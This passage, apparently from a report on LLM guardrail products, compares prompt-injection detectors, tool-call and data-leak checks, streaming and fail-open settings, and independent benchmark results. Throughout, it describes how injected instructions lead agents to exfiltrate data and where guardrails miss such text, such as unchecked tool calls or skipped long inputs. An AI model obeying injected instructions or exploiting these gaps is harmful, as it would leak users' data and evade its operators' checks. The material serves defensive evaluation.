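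These are the vendor's own figures, from a fixed set of attacks. The unprotected rate was also much lower than the 58% Bhagwatkar and colleagues measured with GPT-4o, so the final rates from the two tests are not comparable. On a private dataset, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 2.5%. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes AlignmentCheck as "still experimental", although Meta already used LlamaFirewall in its own products and services.

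Li and colleagues, most of whom work at Uber, got a very different result. In their AgentDojo test, LlamaFirewall caught 37 of 38 attacks but also flagged 21 of 55 harmless tasks. They were comparing it with their own product, and they describe a configuration built on Llama Guard 3 and simple rules, without mentioning AlignmentCheck. Their result is therefore weak evidence about the version Meta tested, but it shows how much a guardrail's performance depends on its configuration.

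Comparing actions with the request works best when the request is specific. If the manager writes "deal with today's email", sending a document that a supplier asked for may be part of the job. *AutoDojo* measured how the specificity of the request affects the agent itself by sorting AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user left open. In banking tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash and no defence, attacks succeeded 67% of the time when the user left the action open, 23% for tasks in between, and 14% when the user specified everything. The general pattern was the same when the agents had defences.

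### Inspecting tool calls and outgoing data

To send the customer list, the agent has to call the email tool with a recipient, a message and perhaps an attachment. A product that intercepts this call can apply fixed rules, such as holding every message to an address outside the company or searching the attachment for customer records with the data-leak prevention methods described earlier. *AgentWall* (2026) presents a system that intercepts tool calls, file operations and computer commands before they run, whereas most guardrails filter text. The Mozilla.ai post *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* points out that developers have trained most guard models on an agent's inputs and outputs, not on the steps in between.

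An agent can also leak data without sending a message. When it opens a web page, the site's owner receives any data included in the address. In Meta's example, the travel agent would have leaked the user's chat history this way. A product therefore has to check the links an agent opens as well as its emails. It can allow only approved sites or search each address for confidential data before the request goes out.

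Fixed rules can't determine whether a particular task needs the data, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model, the "Minimizer", to decide. It receives the user's request, a description of the tool and the contents of the call, and removes anything the task doesn't require. It would strip the customer list from the outgoing message because a summary doesn't need it. On AgentDojo, the Minimizer cut attack success from 58% to 18%, but usefulness fell from 83% to 70% because it sometimes removed information that the tool needed.

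The same team's "Sanitizer" deletes suspicious instructions from what the tool returns and passes on the rest, so the manager would still get a summary of all 40 emails. With the Sanitizer, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and usefulness was 74%. Adding the Minimizer brought no further protection and reduced usefulness to 58%. On Agent Security Bench, the Sanitizer reduced attack success from 69% to 16%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues argue that AgentDojo's attacks are so weak that a simple defence can score well, so they don't treat the perfect score as proof of security.

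### Monitoring connections to tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The program that runs the agent, called the host, connects to MCP servers, and each server offers tools such as file access or database search. The standard saves developers from writing a separate connection for every tool. However, third parties write many of the servers, and a tool may do something other than its description suggests. One public directory listed more than 16,800 servers in 2025.

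A company can inspect this traffic at a network gateway between the agent and the servers, or with a sensor on the employee's computer. A gateway can stop a call before it runs. Li and colleagues argue that a gateway lacks context, because it may inspect the outgoing message with the customer list but not the manager's request for a summary. They also say gateways require changes to the host and don't work with streamed responses.

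Uber therefore uses a sensor that reads the records coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code keep on each computer. From these records, it reconstructs the user's request, the agent's reasoning and every tool call. GPT-4o then screens each session, and Claude Sonnet 4 investigates the suspicious ones. The second model can read a tool's source code, look up known attacks and check company policy.

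In a test with 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks, Uber's system caught 28 attacks and raised no false alarms. LlamaFirewall, in the configuration Li and colleagues used, caught 8 and raised 40 false alarms. When Uber's system could not read the source code, its detection rate fell from 67% to 57%. Li and colleagues designed both the system and the test, and the results in actual use were less impressive. The system processes more than 10,000 sessions a day, and Uber's analysts judged 49% of its alerts to be false. Another 17% were real detections of harmless activity, mostly by Uber's own security testers. Many of the false alarms came from complex sessions, such as an agent analysing a large body of code.

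The sensor also runs only once an hour, so a customer list could leak before anyone saw an alert. Uber found hundreds of passwords and keys that employees had accidentally shared outside the company, but often too late to prevent exposure. It then added a check that uses patterns and entropy to scan each prompt for keys before the assistant sends it. Of 212 strings it flagged, 206 were real keys. Li and colleagues found that simple checks work well for keys but fail when an attack can be recognised only by understanding what a tool does.

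### Combining the checks

*A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, by Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), tests several layers of checks together on a customer-service chatbot that retrieves documents. One layer screens the user's message. Another labels each part of the prompt by its source, sets which sources the model should prioritize, and scans the retrieved documents for known attack phrases. The last layer checks the answer for leaked instructions, harmful content and unusual behaviour. The table gives averages for three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

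| Protection | Attacks that succeed | Harmless questions wrongly blocked or altered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 0% |
| User's message only | 44.2% | 5.1% |
| Source labels and document scan only | 51.8% | 1.3% |
| Answer only | 38.6% | 6.7% |
| All three | 11.3% | 4.8% |
| NeMo Guardrails, an open-source alternative | 35.1% | 8.4% |

The layers worked better together than their separate results would suggest. If they had stopped attacks independently of one another, about 17% would have succeeded. The observed rate of 11.3% is plausible if the layers stop different attacks, such as direct and indirect injections. The three layers together added only about 61 milliseconds of latency.

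The false-positive rate is harder to believe. One layer can't undo another's block, so using all three should produce at least as many false alarms as screening the user's message alone. Ahmed and colleagues explain that the source labels keep attacks from reaching the final check, but that doesn't account for the false-positive rate, because harmless questions contain no attacks.

The results on attacks may also be too optimistic. The test used 284 attacks. Many examples in the full dataset were AI-generated rewordings of others, so the training and test data may overlap. None of the attackers adapted to the defence.

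### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in June 2025, showed that a widely used assistant could have this kind of weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, describes it as a command injection that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network, and rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, an attacker could have extracted sensitive information from the Microsoft 365 services connected to a user's Copilot. The security company Aim Security, which described the flaw to SC Media, called it "zero-click" because the victim did not have to click on anything.

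Microsoft had to patch Copilot, so the service's existing protections had evidently not closed the gap. The company said that nobody had exploited the flaw in real attacks and that customers did not need to act. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record also lists no known exploitation. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* describes a later command injection flaw in Copilot that could also disclose information, and Microsoft has fixed that flaw too. Because Copilot is a hosted service, customers had to rely on Microsoft for both repairs.

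## How do commercial products combine these checks?

A company that builds its own assistant has more control than a Copilot customer. It can choose a guardrail product, decide which checks run, and write the policy that determines how the system responds to their results.

Suppose a customer writes to the garden shop's assistant, "Forget my last email. You charged my card, 4111 1111 1111 1111, twice for the green lawnmower." This complaint is harmless but starts with "Forget", like the lawnmower order that a classifier could mistake for an attack. It also contains a card number.

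### One request from start to finish

If the shop uses Bedrock Guardrails, the request goes through the steps that AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes:

1. The application combines the customer's message with the system prompt and the order records, and sends the prompt to Bedrock.
2. The guardrail runs all the input checks in the shop's policy at the same time.
3. If a check blocks the input, Bedrock discards the model call and returns a message that the shop wrote in advance.
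4. Otherwise the model answers, and the guardrail checks the answer.
5. The application receives the answer unchanged, the answer with confidential data masked, or the prepared message.

Running the checks in parallel saves time. If four checks take 10, 20, 50 and 90 milliseconds, they take 170 milliseconds one after another but only 90 together. Blocking early also saves money. If the guardrail blocks the input, the shop pays only for the input check. If it blocks the answer, the shop pays for the input check, the model and the output check.

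Some products can also check the input while the model is writing its answer. Writer, a company that sells software for building AI agents, calls this a "during-call" guardrail. The product holds the answer until the check finishes, so the check adds no delay if it finishes before the model does. But the model has already received the input, so the check can't keep a card number from reaching an outside model.

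Parallel checks have a similar problem when another company runs one of them, because that company receives the original message, including the card number. Writer therefore lets customers run data-leak prevention before an external guardrail. The shop could mask the card number first and send only the masked text to the outside detector, but the second check would have to wait for the first to finish.

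The operator also decides how much of the prompt each check scans. Google Cloud's *Sanitize prompts and responses* tells developers to send its guardrail, Model Armor, only the user's latest message, without the system prompt or earlier conversation. Like Microsoft's default filter, Model Armor can therefore miss a request that is harmful only in context. According to AWS, Bedrock customers can also limit input checks to the user's words and leave out search results. This probably prevents some false alarms, but the guardrail then skips the text where indirect injections arrive.

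### How a policy turns results into an action

Each check produces its own result, and the policy gives each result an action. The garden shop's policy might treat the complaint like this (the results are invented):

| Check | Result | The shop's rule | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt attack | Low confidence | Block at medium confidence or above | Allow |
| Harmful content | No match | Block at high confidence | Allow |
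| Confidential data | Card number | Mask | Mask |
| Custom topic: payment disputes | Match | Log and notify staff | Alert |

The product would mask the card number, alert the staff and pass the message to the model. If any rule had required a block, the block would normally have overridden the other actions.

A small change in the policy can reverse the outcome. Model Armor has three thresholds: "High", "Medium and above" and "Low and above". At "Low and above", the shop would refuse to discuss a double charge because the customer wrote "Forget my last email". Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* warns that this setting can block a lot of harmless text. It suggests starting with "Medium and above" for prompt attacks and "High" for hate speech and harassment.

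Companies can also have several policies in force at once. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains how they interact on Google's model platform. A company can define "floor settings", which are minimum protections for requests from all its projects, and the platform has its own safety filters. If a request uses both, both run and the more restrictive result applies. But if a developer attaches a template (a set of filters and thresholds) to a request, the template overrides the floor settings and the platform does not apply its own filters. An administrator who checks only the floor settings may therefore misjudge what protects a particular application.

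Masking depends more than any other action on how a company connects the product, so under the same rule the customer's refund request could either go through or be blocked. When Model Armor runs inside Google's model platform, it can find and mask the card number, but it doesn't pass the masked text back. If the shop has chosen to enforce its policy, Model Armor blocks the whole message instead. Bifrost, a gateway between applications and models, takes the masked text from the same Google service and passes it on in place of the original. Redpanda, which sells another such gateway, masks answers for every model provider but masks inputs only for models on Amazon Bedrock. With other providers, it blocks any input that it would otherwise mask.

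Most products also have a mode that records results without acting on them, so a company can test a policy on real traffic. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* calls it detect mode, and Google calls it "Inspect only". Google's floor settings default to this mode on its model platform, so a company that turns them on without changing the mode won't block anything. It also won't see the results unless it has enabled Google's logging service.

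When a product blocks a message, the application needs something to show the user. Check Point AI Guardrails, formerly Lakera Guard, can run through Apache APISIX, an open-source gateway. According to Apache APISIX's *ai-lakera-guard*, the gateway by default returns the refusal as if the model had written it, with the status code for success. The application needs no special code to display it, but a monitoring tool that counts only error codes won't count these blocks. The gateway can add the reason for a block to the refusal, but Apache APISIX recommends against this in production because it exposes details of the security policy.

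### Answers that appear word by word

Many chatbots stream their answers, displaying them while the model is still writing, so a guardrail has to judge unfinished text. For example, a sentence that begins "The card we refunded was" is harmless until the card number appears.

AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways Bedrock can check an answer as it streams. In the default, synchronous mode, Bedrock holds back each piece of the answer until the guardrail has checked it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock sends each piece to the user immediately while the guardrail checks it in the background, and cuts off the rest of the answer if the guardrail finds a violation. Asynchronous mode can't mask confidential data, since the data may already be on the user's screen.

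Microsoft offers the same two options. According to Microsoft's *Content streaming*, its asynchronous filter reports a violation within about 1,000 characters of the offending text. At 100 tokens a second and an average of four characters a token, the user could see the text for two and a half seconds before the stream stops. Microsoft recommends that the application then remove what it has displayed, but the user may already have read it. Microsoft suggests the asynchronous filter for uses such as internal developer tools, and the default for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

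Gateways are often less flexible. When APISIX enforces Lakera's verdicts on a streamed answer, it holds the entire answer, checks it once and then releases it. F5's guardrail product, which can also sit between an application and a model, returns the answer in one block even when the application requests a stream. If the model generates 100 tokens a second, a customer waiting for a 300-token answer sees nothing for three seconds and then receives it all at once.

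The size of the pieces in which text is checked affects accuracy as well as delay. Streaming checks entered preview in May 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes*. One mode collects the whole text before checking it, and the other processes each piece as it arrives. A filter that checked every piece separately could miss a card number split between two pieces.

### When the checker is down

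A guardrail service can be slow, overloaded or unavailable. When that happens, a product either fails open, letting messages through unchecked so the assistant keeps running, or fails closed, blocking messages and taking the assistant offline.

When a check can't run, some products let the request through by default (fail open) and others block it. Google's model platform lets requests continue unscreened if Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, so receiving a normal answer doesn't prove that Model Armor checked it. APISIX blocks a request if it can't reach Lakera, and MuleSoft, whose gateway can call Bedrock Guardrails, rejects the request with an error. Both wait up to five seconds by default, and both let the operator choose to fail open.

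The setting still applies during a trial in APISIX's log-only mode, which changes only what happens to messages that Lakera flags. A company that just wanted to observe its traffic could therefore find its assistant refusing every customer during a Lakera outage.

Suppose the model and the guardrail each work 99.9% of the time, so each is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. If the guardrail fails closed and the two break down at different times, the assistant is unavailable for about 86 minutes. If the guardrail fails open, the assistant is unavailable for only 43 minutes but runs unprotected for another 43. Failing open is probably better for an assistant that answers questions about lawnmowers, but if an agent can issue refunds or read the customer list, 43 unprotected minutes could do far more harm than 43 more minutes of downtime.

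Individual checks can also fail. Model Armor's filters for prompt attacks and harmful content process at most 65,536 tokens, and Google Cloud states that they return "EXECUTION_SKIPPED" if they find no match in a longer text. An application that acts only on matches would treat this result the same as "NO_MATCH_FOUND", so it would fail open on these texts even when the service was working normally.

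Heavy traffic can have the same effect as an outage. Google's default quota is 1,200 calls a minute for each project. If 500 customers a minute each send one message, checking every message and its answer takes 1,000 calls, which leaves room for only 100 more messages a minute on a busy day.

### Where a product can sit

A guardrail can check only the text that passes through its position.

| Position | What it can check | What it usually can't see |
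|---|---|---|
| Inside the cloud platform that runs the model | Prompts and answers for models on that platform | Calls to models elsewhere |
| At a gateway between applications and models | Traffic from many applications to many models | Traffic that takes another route |
| As an API that the application calls | Any text the developer sends, at any step | Any text the developer forgets to send |
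| In an employee's browser | What the employee types, pastes or uploads on a web page | AI use in other programs, and what happens on the AI company's servers |
| In a web firewall | Messages between a website and its visitors | Documents and tool results that the application adds later |

The model platform is the easiest place to start, because the developer may only have to change a setting. But the platform receives the finished prompt as one text, so Microsoft's platform filter can detect indirect attacks only if the application marks where each document begins and ends. Google's platform integration has narrower coverage, checking text in non-streaming requests to Gemini models but not uploaded files. If the garden shop's customer attached the invoice as a PDF, the application would have to send it to Model Armor separately.

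A gateway suits a company that uses several models, because one policy can cover all of them. Its weak point is the connection between the gateway and the detector. According to Agent Security Index's *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, a directory of products, Check Point's service can screen an agent's tool calls. But the APISIX plug-in doesn't send it the contents of those calls, and an answer that consists only of a tool call passes unchecked. If an agent tried to email the customer list to an outsider, the plug-in would not send the list to Check Point for screening. By default, APISIX also passes any request that did not go through its AI proxy.

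Calling the product as an API gives the developer the most control. The application can check the customer's message, each retrieved document and the answer separately, and treat each differently. Model Armor's API accepts text, documents and images, whereas most of its integrations accept only text. But according to Google Cloud, Model Armor only returns a verdict when called this way, so the developer has to write the code that blocks the message. AWS offers a similar API that applies Bedrock Guardrails without calling a model.

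Some of Google's integrations, including the one with its Apigee gateway, also check intermediate steps such as web search results. If a result breaks the policy, the product blocks the request and logs the event as a check of the user's prompt. An analyst who reads the log quickly could blame the user for an attack that came from a web page.

A browser extension can check what employees send to third-party chatbots on the web. Coding assistants often run outside the browser, so monitoring them requires a sensor on the computer itself, like the one Uber uses. Agent Security Index's *Prisma AIRS* reports that Palo Alto Networks has a product of this kind that inspects Claude Code's prompts, responses and tool calls.

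Cloudflare and Akamai, which carry and filter traffic for websites, include AI checks in their web firewalls. These can protect a public chatbot without any change to its code. The firewall checks a customer's complaint as it arrives, but the application adds the order records and calls the model afterwards, usually behind the firewall. An instruction hidden in a supplier's email would not pass through the firewall at all.

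### How the products compare

The next table compares five commercial products and one open-source toolkit. The details for Amazon, Microsoft and Google come from the vendors' documentation. Those for the other three come mainly from Agent Security Index, which checks its entries against vendors' websites and other public sources. A dash means the index lists no input limit.

| Product | What it checks for | Position | Input limits | Actions |
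|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Prompt attacks, harmful content, denied topics, listed words, personal data, answers that contradict their sources | Model platform, API | First 100 words of text in an image | Block, mask, detect only |
| Azure AI Content Safety with Purview | Prompt attacks, harmful content, copyrighted text, unsupported answers, unsuitable tool use; Purview adds data-leak prevention | Model platform, API; Purview works in Microsoft 365 | For prompt attacks, 10,000 characters of prompt and up to five documents totalling 10,000 characters | Block, annotate; Purview can keep labelled files out of answers |
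| Google Model Armor | Prompt attacks, harmful content, confidential data, malicious links | Model platform, gateway, load balancer, API | 65,536 tokens for attacks and harmful content, 130,000 for confidential data, 4 MB per file | Block, log only, mask in some positions |
| Check Point AI Guardrails (formerly Lakera Guard) | Prompt attacks, harmful content, data leaks, agents that break policy | API, which a gateway can call | – | Returns a verdict; the APISIX gateway blocks or logs |
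| Palo Alto Prisma AIRS | Hidden instructions and confidential data, including in tool traffic | Gateway, employees' computers, connection to Claude Enterprise | – | Block, mask |
| NeMo Guardrails (open source) | Jailbreaks, unsafe content, forbidden topics | The application's own code | – | Whatever the operator programs |

Cisco AI Defense competes with Prisma AIRS, and Agent Security Index puts both in its category for the security of running agents.

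All six products check for some combination of attacks, harmful content and confidential content, but similar names don't guarantee the same coverage. Microsoft's list of functions for Azure AI Content Safety doesn't include detecting personal data, so a customer may also need Purview or another product. Microsoft also states that customers can't use the service to detect illegal images of child exploitation, whereas Model Armor has a mandatory filter for references to child sexual abuse.

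About a third of the coverage entries in Zeltser's catalogue describe a function that Zeltser classes as outside the product's central purpose. A vendor may have built a good attack detector and added data-leak prevention later, or the other way round, which is another reason to ask about each function separately.

Input limits affect how an application must use a product. Model Armor's limit for prompt attacks is about 262,000 characters, about 26 times the Prompt Shields limit for one prompt. Prompt Shields also accepts no more than five documents per call, so the application would need at least eight calls to check the 40 emails in the garden shop manager's inbox. Some gateways split the text automatically. API7's *Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails* describes one that divides long texts into pieces of up to 10,000 characters and checks each piece. Each extra piece adds another chance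 of a false alarm, as with Meta's Prompt Guard.

### The arithmetic of stacking

Adding checks to a policy adds false alarms. Suppose a product runs four checks on every request, and each wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. If their errors are independent, at least one check flags about 3.9% of harmless requests (1 − 0.99⁴). Out of 10,000 harmless requests a day, that is 394, compared with 100 for a single check. Running four similar checks on the answers as well would flag about 7.7% of harmless exchanges (1 − 0.99⁸). To keep the total for four checks at 1%, the operator would have to set each one to flag only about 0.25% of harmless requests.

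Checks are not independent in practice, because they process the same text and often respond to the same features. A teacher's question about how a famous jailbreak produced violent threats may trigger both the attack detector and the violence filter. Different vendors may also train their detectors on the same public collections of attacks, which can lead the detectors to make the same mistakes.

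The product flags fewer harmless requests when its checks flag the same ones. Suppose all four checks flag the same 40 of the 10,000 harmless requests, and each flags another 60 that no other check flags. The product then flags 40 + (4 × 60) = 280 requests, or 2.8%. The total would be 1% with complete overlap and 4% with none, so the figure of 3.9% is close to the worst case.

If two detectors miss the same attacks, the second adds cost but no protection. The same problem arises when a guardrail and the model fail on the same jailbreaks. A company that wants a second detector should test which attacks each one misses, since detection rates alone don't show how much those misses overlap.

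An operator could cut false alarms by requiring at least two checks to flag a request before the product blocks it. If four independent checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless requests, only about 0.06% of those requests would trigger two or more. This rule makes sense for detectors that look for the same thing, but not for checks with different functions. Only the data-leak check is meant to detect a card number, so the product wouldn't block a request that triggered that check alone.

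### Start-ups, buyers and single suppliers

Many specialist guardrail products began at start-ups that larger companies have since bought.

| Start-up | Buyer | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | Deal completed in July 2025; Prisma AIRS includes its technology |
| CalypsoAI | F5 | Deal completed in September 2025; the product became F5 AI Guardrails |
| Lakera | Check Point | Deal announced in 2025; Lakera Guard became Check Point AI Guardrails |
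| Pangea | CrowdStrike | Deal announced on the same day as Lakera's |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | The product became part of SentinelOne's Singularity platform |
| Guardrails AI | Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers | Deal announced in September 2026 |

Check Point did not publish a price for Lakera, but SecurityWeek's *Check Point to Acquire AI Security Firm Lakera* gives a reported figure of $300 million. By July 2026, buyers had absorbed more than one in ten of the products in Zeltser's catalogue. Older tests are now hard to use because a score for "Lakera Guard" or "CalypsoAI" may describe an earlier version of a product that has since changed its name and owner.

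Buying every check from one large supplier has practical advantages. The company writes one policy and reads one log, so it can see when the same account sets off the attack detector one day and the data-leak check the next. The supplier may already provide the company's firewall or the security software on the company's computers, which leaves less to install. Fewer outside companies receive the confidential text that the checks scan.

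However, when one supplier provides every check, a single outage can disable them all, and the detectors may share blind spots. The customer is also less able to resist a price rise once its policies exist only in that supplier's format. A hosted product can also change without the customer doing anything. AWS updates the models behind Bedrock Guardrails automatically and recommends that customers keep testing, since a threshold that worked well before an update may flag different messages afterward.

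Zeltser advises buyers to ask in advance what happens to their contract if the vendor changes hands, whether they can take their data with them, and how they would move to another product. Open-source software carries this risk too. LLM Guard, a free set of scanners for prompts and answers, also has a corporate parent, and its developers stopped maintaining it in July 2026. Companies that built it into their applications can keep running the code, but they have to update it themselves to handle new attacks.

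## How much do the products catch in independent tests?

When Check Point (2025) announced that it was buying Lakera, it advertised detection rates above 98%, false positives below 0.5% and a delay of less than 50 milliseconds. At those rates, Lakera Guard would miss fewer than 20 of every 1,000 attacks and wrongly flag fewer than 5 of every 1,000 harmless texts. Check Point didn't name a test set or describe its method in the announcement, so outsiders can't repeat the measurement. It also didn't specify whether both rates come from the same threshold.

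Outside testers have measured Lakera Guard and its competitors several times, and their results differ widely from the claim and from each other.

### Moderation filters in BELLS-O

The broadest independent comparison is BELLS-O, which Waibl and two colleagues published in June 2026 and later revised. None of the three works for a guardrail vendor, and the UK's AI Security Institute supported the project with a grant. BELLS-O tested 33 systems from 17 developers and measured each system's detection rate, false-positive rate, delay and cost. Some were specialised guard models and attack detectors, and the others were general-purpose models given a short prompt to answer 1 for a harmful text and 0 for a harmless one.

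The moderation test had 1,100 harmful requests, 100 in each of eleven categories, and 300 harmless ones. Waibl and colleagues left out borderline cases, so the test is probably easier than real traffic. The table shows ten of the 24 systems tested. The costs are for 1,000 requests, processed one at a time.

| System | Type | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
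| Qwen3Guard 8B | Specialised | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 s | $0.06 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | Specialised | 93.1% | 0.3% | 0.19 s | $0.13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | General | 92.1% | 0.9% | 1.42 s | $0.39 |
| Lakera Guard | Specialised | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 s | Free tier |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 s | $0.49 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Specialised | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 s | Free |
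| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 s | $0.05 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Specialised | 52.9% | 1.7% | – | – |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Specialised | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 s | $0.02 |

The best specialised and general-purpose systems were about equally accurate. Qwen3Guard's lead over gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, was not statistically significant. The median specialised system was about five times faster than the median general-purpose one, partly because the testers ran many of the specialised models on a server they controlled, which avoided network delays. Among systems they reached over the internet, the specialised ones were still about three times faster.

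Cost depended more on how the testers ran a model than on its type. Qwen3Guard cost 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it processed them one at a time and 0.4 cents when it processed them in large batches. Batching this way requires heavy traffic, so a shop that gets a few messages an hour can't do it.

Azure's average of 53% combines very different results for different kinds of harm. Its filter caught at least 90% of the requests involving hate, sexual content and self-harm, and 74% of those involving physical harm, which correspond to its four categories. It has no category for privacy violations or for hacking and malware, and it caught only 13% and 7% of those requests, respectively. The Azure figures come from a single run, while the other systems judged every request five times, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. A company that wants to block only Azure's four kinds of harm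 would therefore see a catch rate higher than 53%.

The false-positive rates are imprecise because the test included only 300 harmless requests. Qwen3Guard flagged none of them, but the 95% confidence interval for its true rate extends to 1.3%. Even a perfect result on 300 requests therefore can't confirm a claimed false-positive rate below 0.5%.

### Jailbreaks and injections in BELLS-O

For jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues used 19,049 prompts from four collections. They disguised harmful requests in many ways, then disguised harmless requests in the same ways. For prompt injection, they used two public collections with 462 attacks and 1,766 harmless texts. The first four systems in the table are dedicated attack detectors, and the rest are general-purpose models.

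| System | Jailbreaks caught | Disguised harmless requests flagged | Injections caught | Harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 95% | 82% | 96% | 14% |
| PIGuard | 73% | 59% | 92% | 0.3% |
| LLM Guard | 63% | 50% | 63% | Under 1% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 52% | 31% | 58% | Under 1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 16% | 66% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88% | 15% | 69% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87% | 16% | 69% | 4% |
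| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% | 14% | 46% | Under 1% |

Lakera Guard caught the most jailbreaks, but it also flagged 82% of the harmless requests disguised with jailbreak techniques. It evidently reacted more to the disguise than to the request itself. This is a mistake only if the operator wants such requests to get through. The garden shop might be happy to block a customer's message that used a jailbreak to ask about a warranty. Meta's definition of an attack for Prompt Guard 2 also ignores whether the request is harmful.

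The 82% therefore doesn't predict how often Lakera Guard would block ordinary customers, who rarely write this way. One of the three collections with harmless requests just repeats a single sentence in hundreds of disguises. Without that collection, the average for Prompt Guard 2 would have been at most 25%.

Lakera's 20% false-positive rate in the moderation test is harder to explain, because those 300 requests were undisguised everyday questions. The rate is more than 40 times the maximum Lakera advertises. The testers used Lakera's default configuration, so a company might get fewer false alarms by changing the settings, but it would probably miss more attacks.

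General-purpose models did much worse on injections than on jailbreaks, partly because they were prompted to judge whether a text was harmful, and an injected instruction often isn't. Waibl and colleagues acknowledge that a prompt about injections might narrow the gap. The dedicated detectors' success may not carry over to agents, which BELLS-O didn't test. PIGuard, for example, missed almost all the AgentDojo attacks in Liu's test.

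Newer general-purpose models mostly raised fewer false alarms without catching more attacks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught about as many jailbreaks as Sonnet 4.5, but flagged 14% of the disguised harmless requests, compared with 26% for Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.4 flagged slightly fewer of these harmless requests than GPT-5.2, but its detection rate was also lower, at 86% compared with 91%. A company that upgrades the model behind its judge should therefore test the judge again.

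Some general-purpose models often failed to return a verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned one for only 1,336 of the 2,228 texts in the injection test, and OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss-20b returned none for about a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. Waibl and colleagues left these cases out of the rates. A company can't ignore them, because its application has to either allow or block the text when there is no verdict.

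Even the best systems in the jailbreak test handled one kind of disguise poorly. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught fewer than half the attacks that used it, and the other two also flagged most harmless requests disguised the same way.

### Seven products with and without the application's instructions

Palit and Woods, researchers at the University of Edinburgh, published an earlier test of named products in May 2025. They found 13 tools, nine of them commercial, but could test only seven because most commercial vendors did not take part. The seven were Lakera Guard, CalypsoAI, Microsoft's Prompt Shields and four open-source tools.

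The test set had 379 attacks and 121 harmless prompts for four imaginary applications: a French translator, a financial assistant, a tool that turns questions into database queries, and a general chatbot. The researchers ran the test once with only the user's text and once with the application's system prompt before it. For comparison, they had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older general-purpose model, classify every prompt.

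| Product | Attacks caught, text only | Harmless prompts flagged, text only | Attacks caught, with instructions | Harmless prompts flagged, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% | 6% | 71% | 14% |
| Microsoft Prompt Shields | 36% | 7% | 48% | 7% |
| CalypsoAI | 30% | 8% | 32% | 10% |
| LLM Guard | 60% | 12% | 56% | 36% |
| Vigil | 52% | 9% | 42% | 4% |
| LangKit (similarity to known attacks) | 22% | 10% | 45% | 15% |
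| Rebuff | 84% | 68% | Timed out | Timed out |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 94% | 44% | 99% | 86% |

Including the system prompt helped Microsoft's product, which caught more attacks with almost no extra false positives. Lakera Guard also caught more, but its false-positive rate more than doubled. LLM Guard caught fewer attacks and produced more false positives. Its detector may have mistaken the system prompt for an attack, since both contain instructions for a model. An operator who sends the whole prompt to a detector should therefore check that it can distinguish the system prompt from the user's text.

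Rebuff caught 84% of attacks but also flagged two-thirds of harmless prompts, and it took an average of 29 seconds per prompt. When the instructions were included, it took three to five minutes and timed out. GPT-3.5 Turbo was fast enough but flagged nearly everything when the instructions were included.

Accuracy, the share of prompts that a product classifies correctly, is a poor measure of usefulness here because 75.8% of the prompts were attacks. A detector that flagged every prompt would have been 75.8% accurate, which is higher than any of the seven products scored in either version of the test. Most of the products would still be far more useful than a detector that blocks everything.

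These results are for old versions, because Palit and Woods searched for tools in August 2024. Other companies have since bought the makers of at least four of the seven products.

### Three cloud platforms at their strictest settings

Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, tested the built-in guardrails of three large cloud platforms before 10 March 2025. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* doesn't name the platforms. Palo Alto Networks sells a competing product, so it benefits if buyers conclude that built-in guardrails are not enough.

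The team used the same language model on every platform, with all the safety filters switched on at their strictest settings. It ran 1,000 harmless prompts, including encyclopaedia questions, maths problems, code-review requests and descriptions of photographs. It also ran 123 jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection. People had already judged that each of these had worked against a model.

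| Platform | Jailbreaks blocked by input filter | Harmless prompts blocked by input filter | Jailbreaks blocked by output filter alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 91% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 3 | 92% | 13.1% | 0% |

Platform 2 offered by far the best balance between blocking jailbreaks and allowing harmless prompts. Platform 3 blocked only two more of the 123 jailbreaks, but 125 more of the 1,000 harmless prompts. Most of its false alarms came from maths questions (95) and code reviews (25), which would rarely matter for a garden shop's chatbot but might often disrupt a maths tutor's. Platform 3 might do better at a looser setting, which the team did not test.

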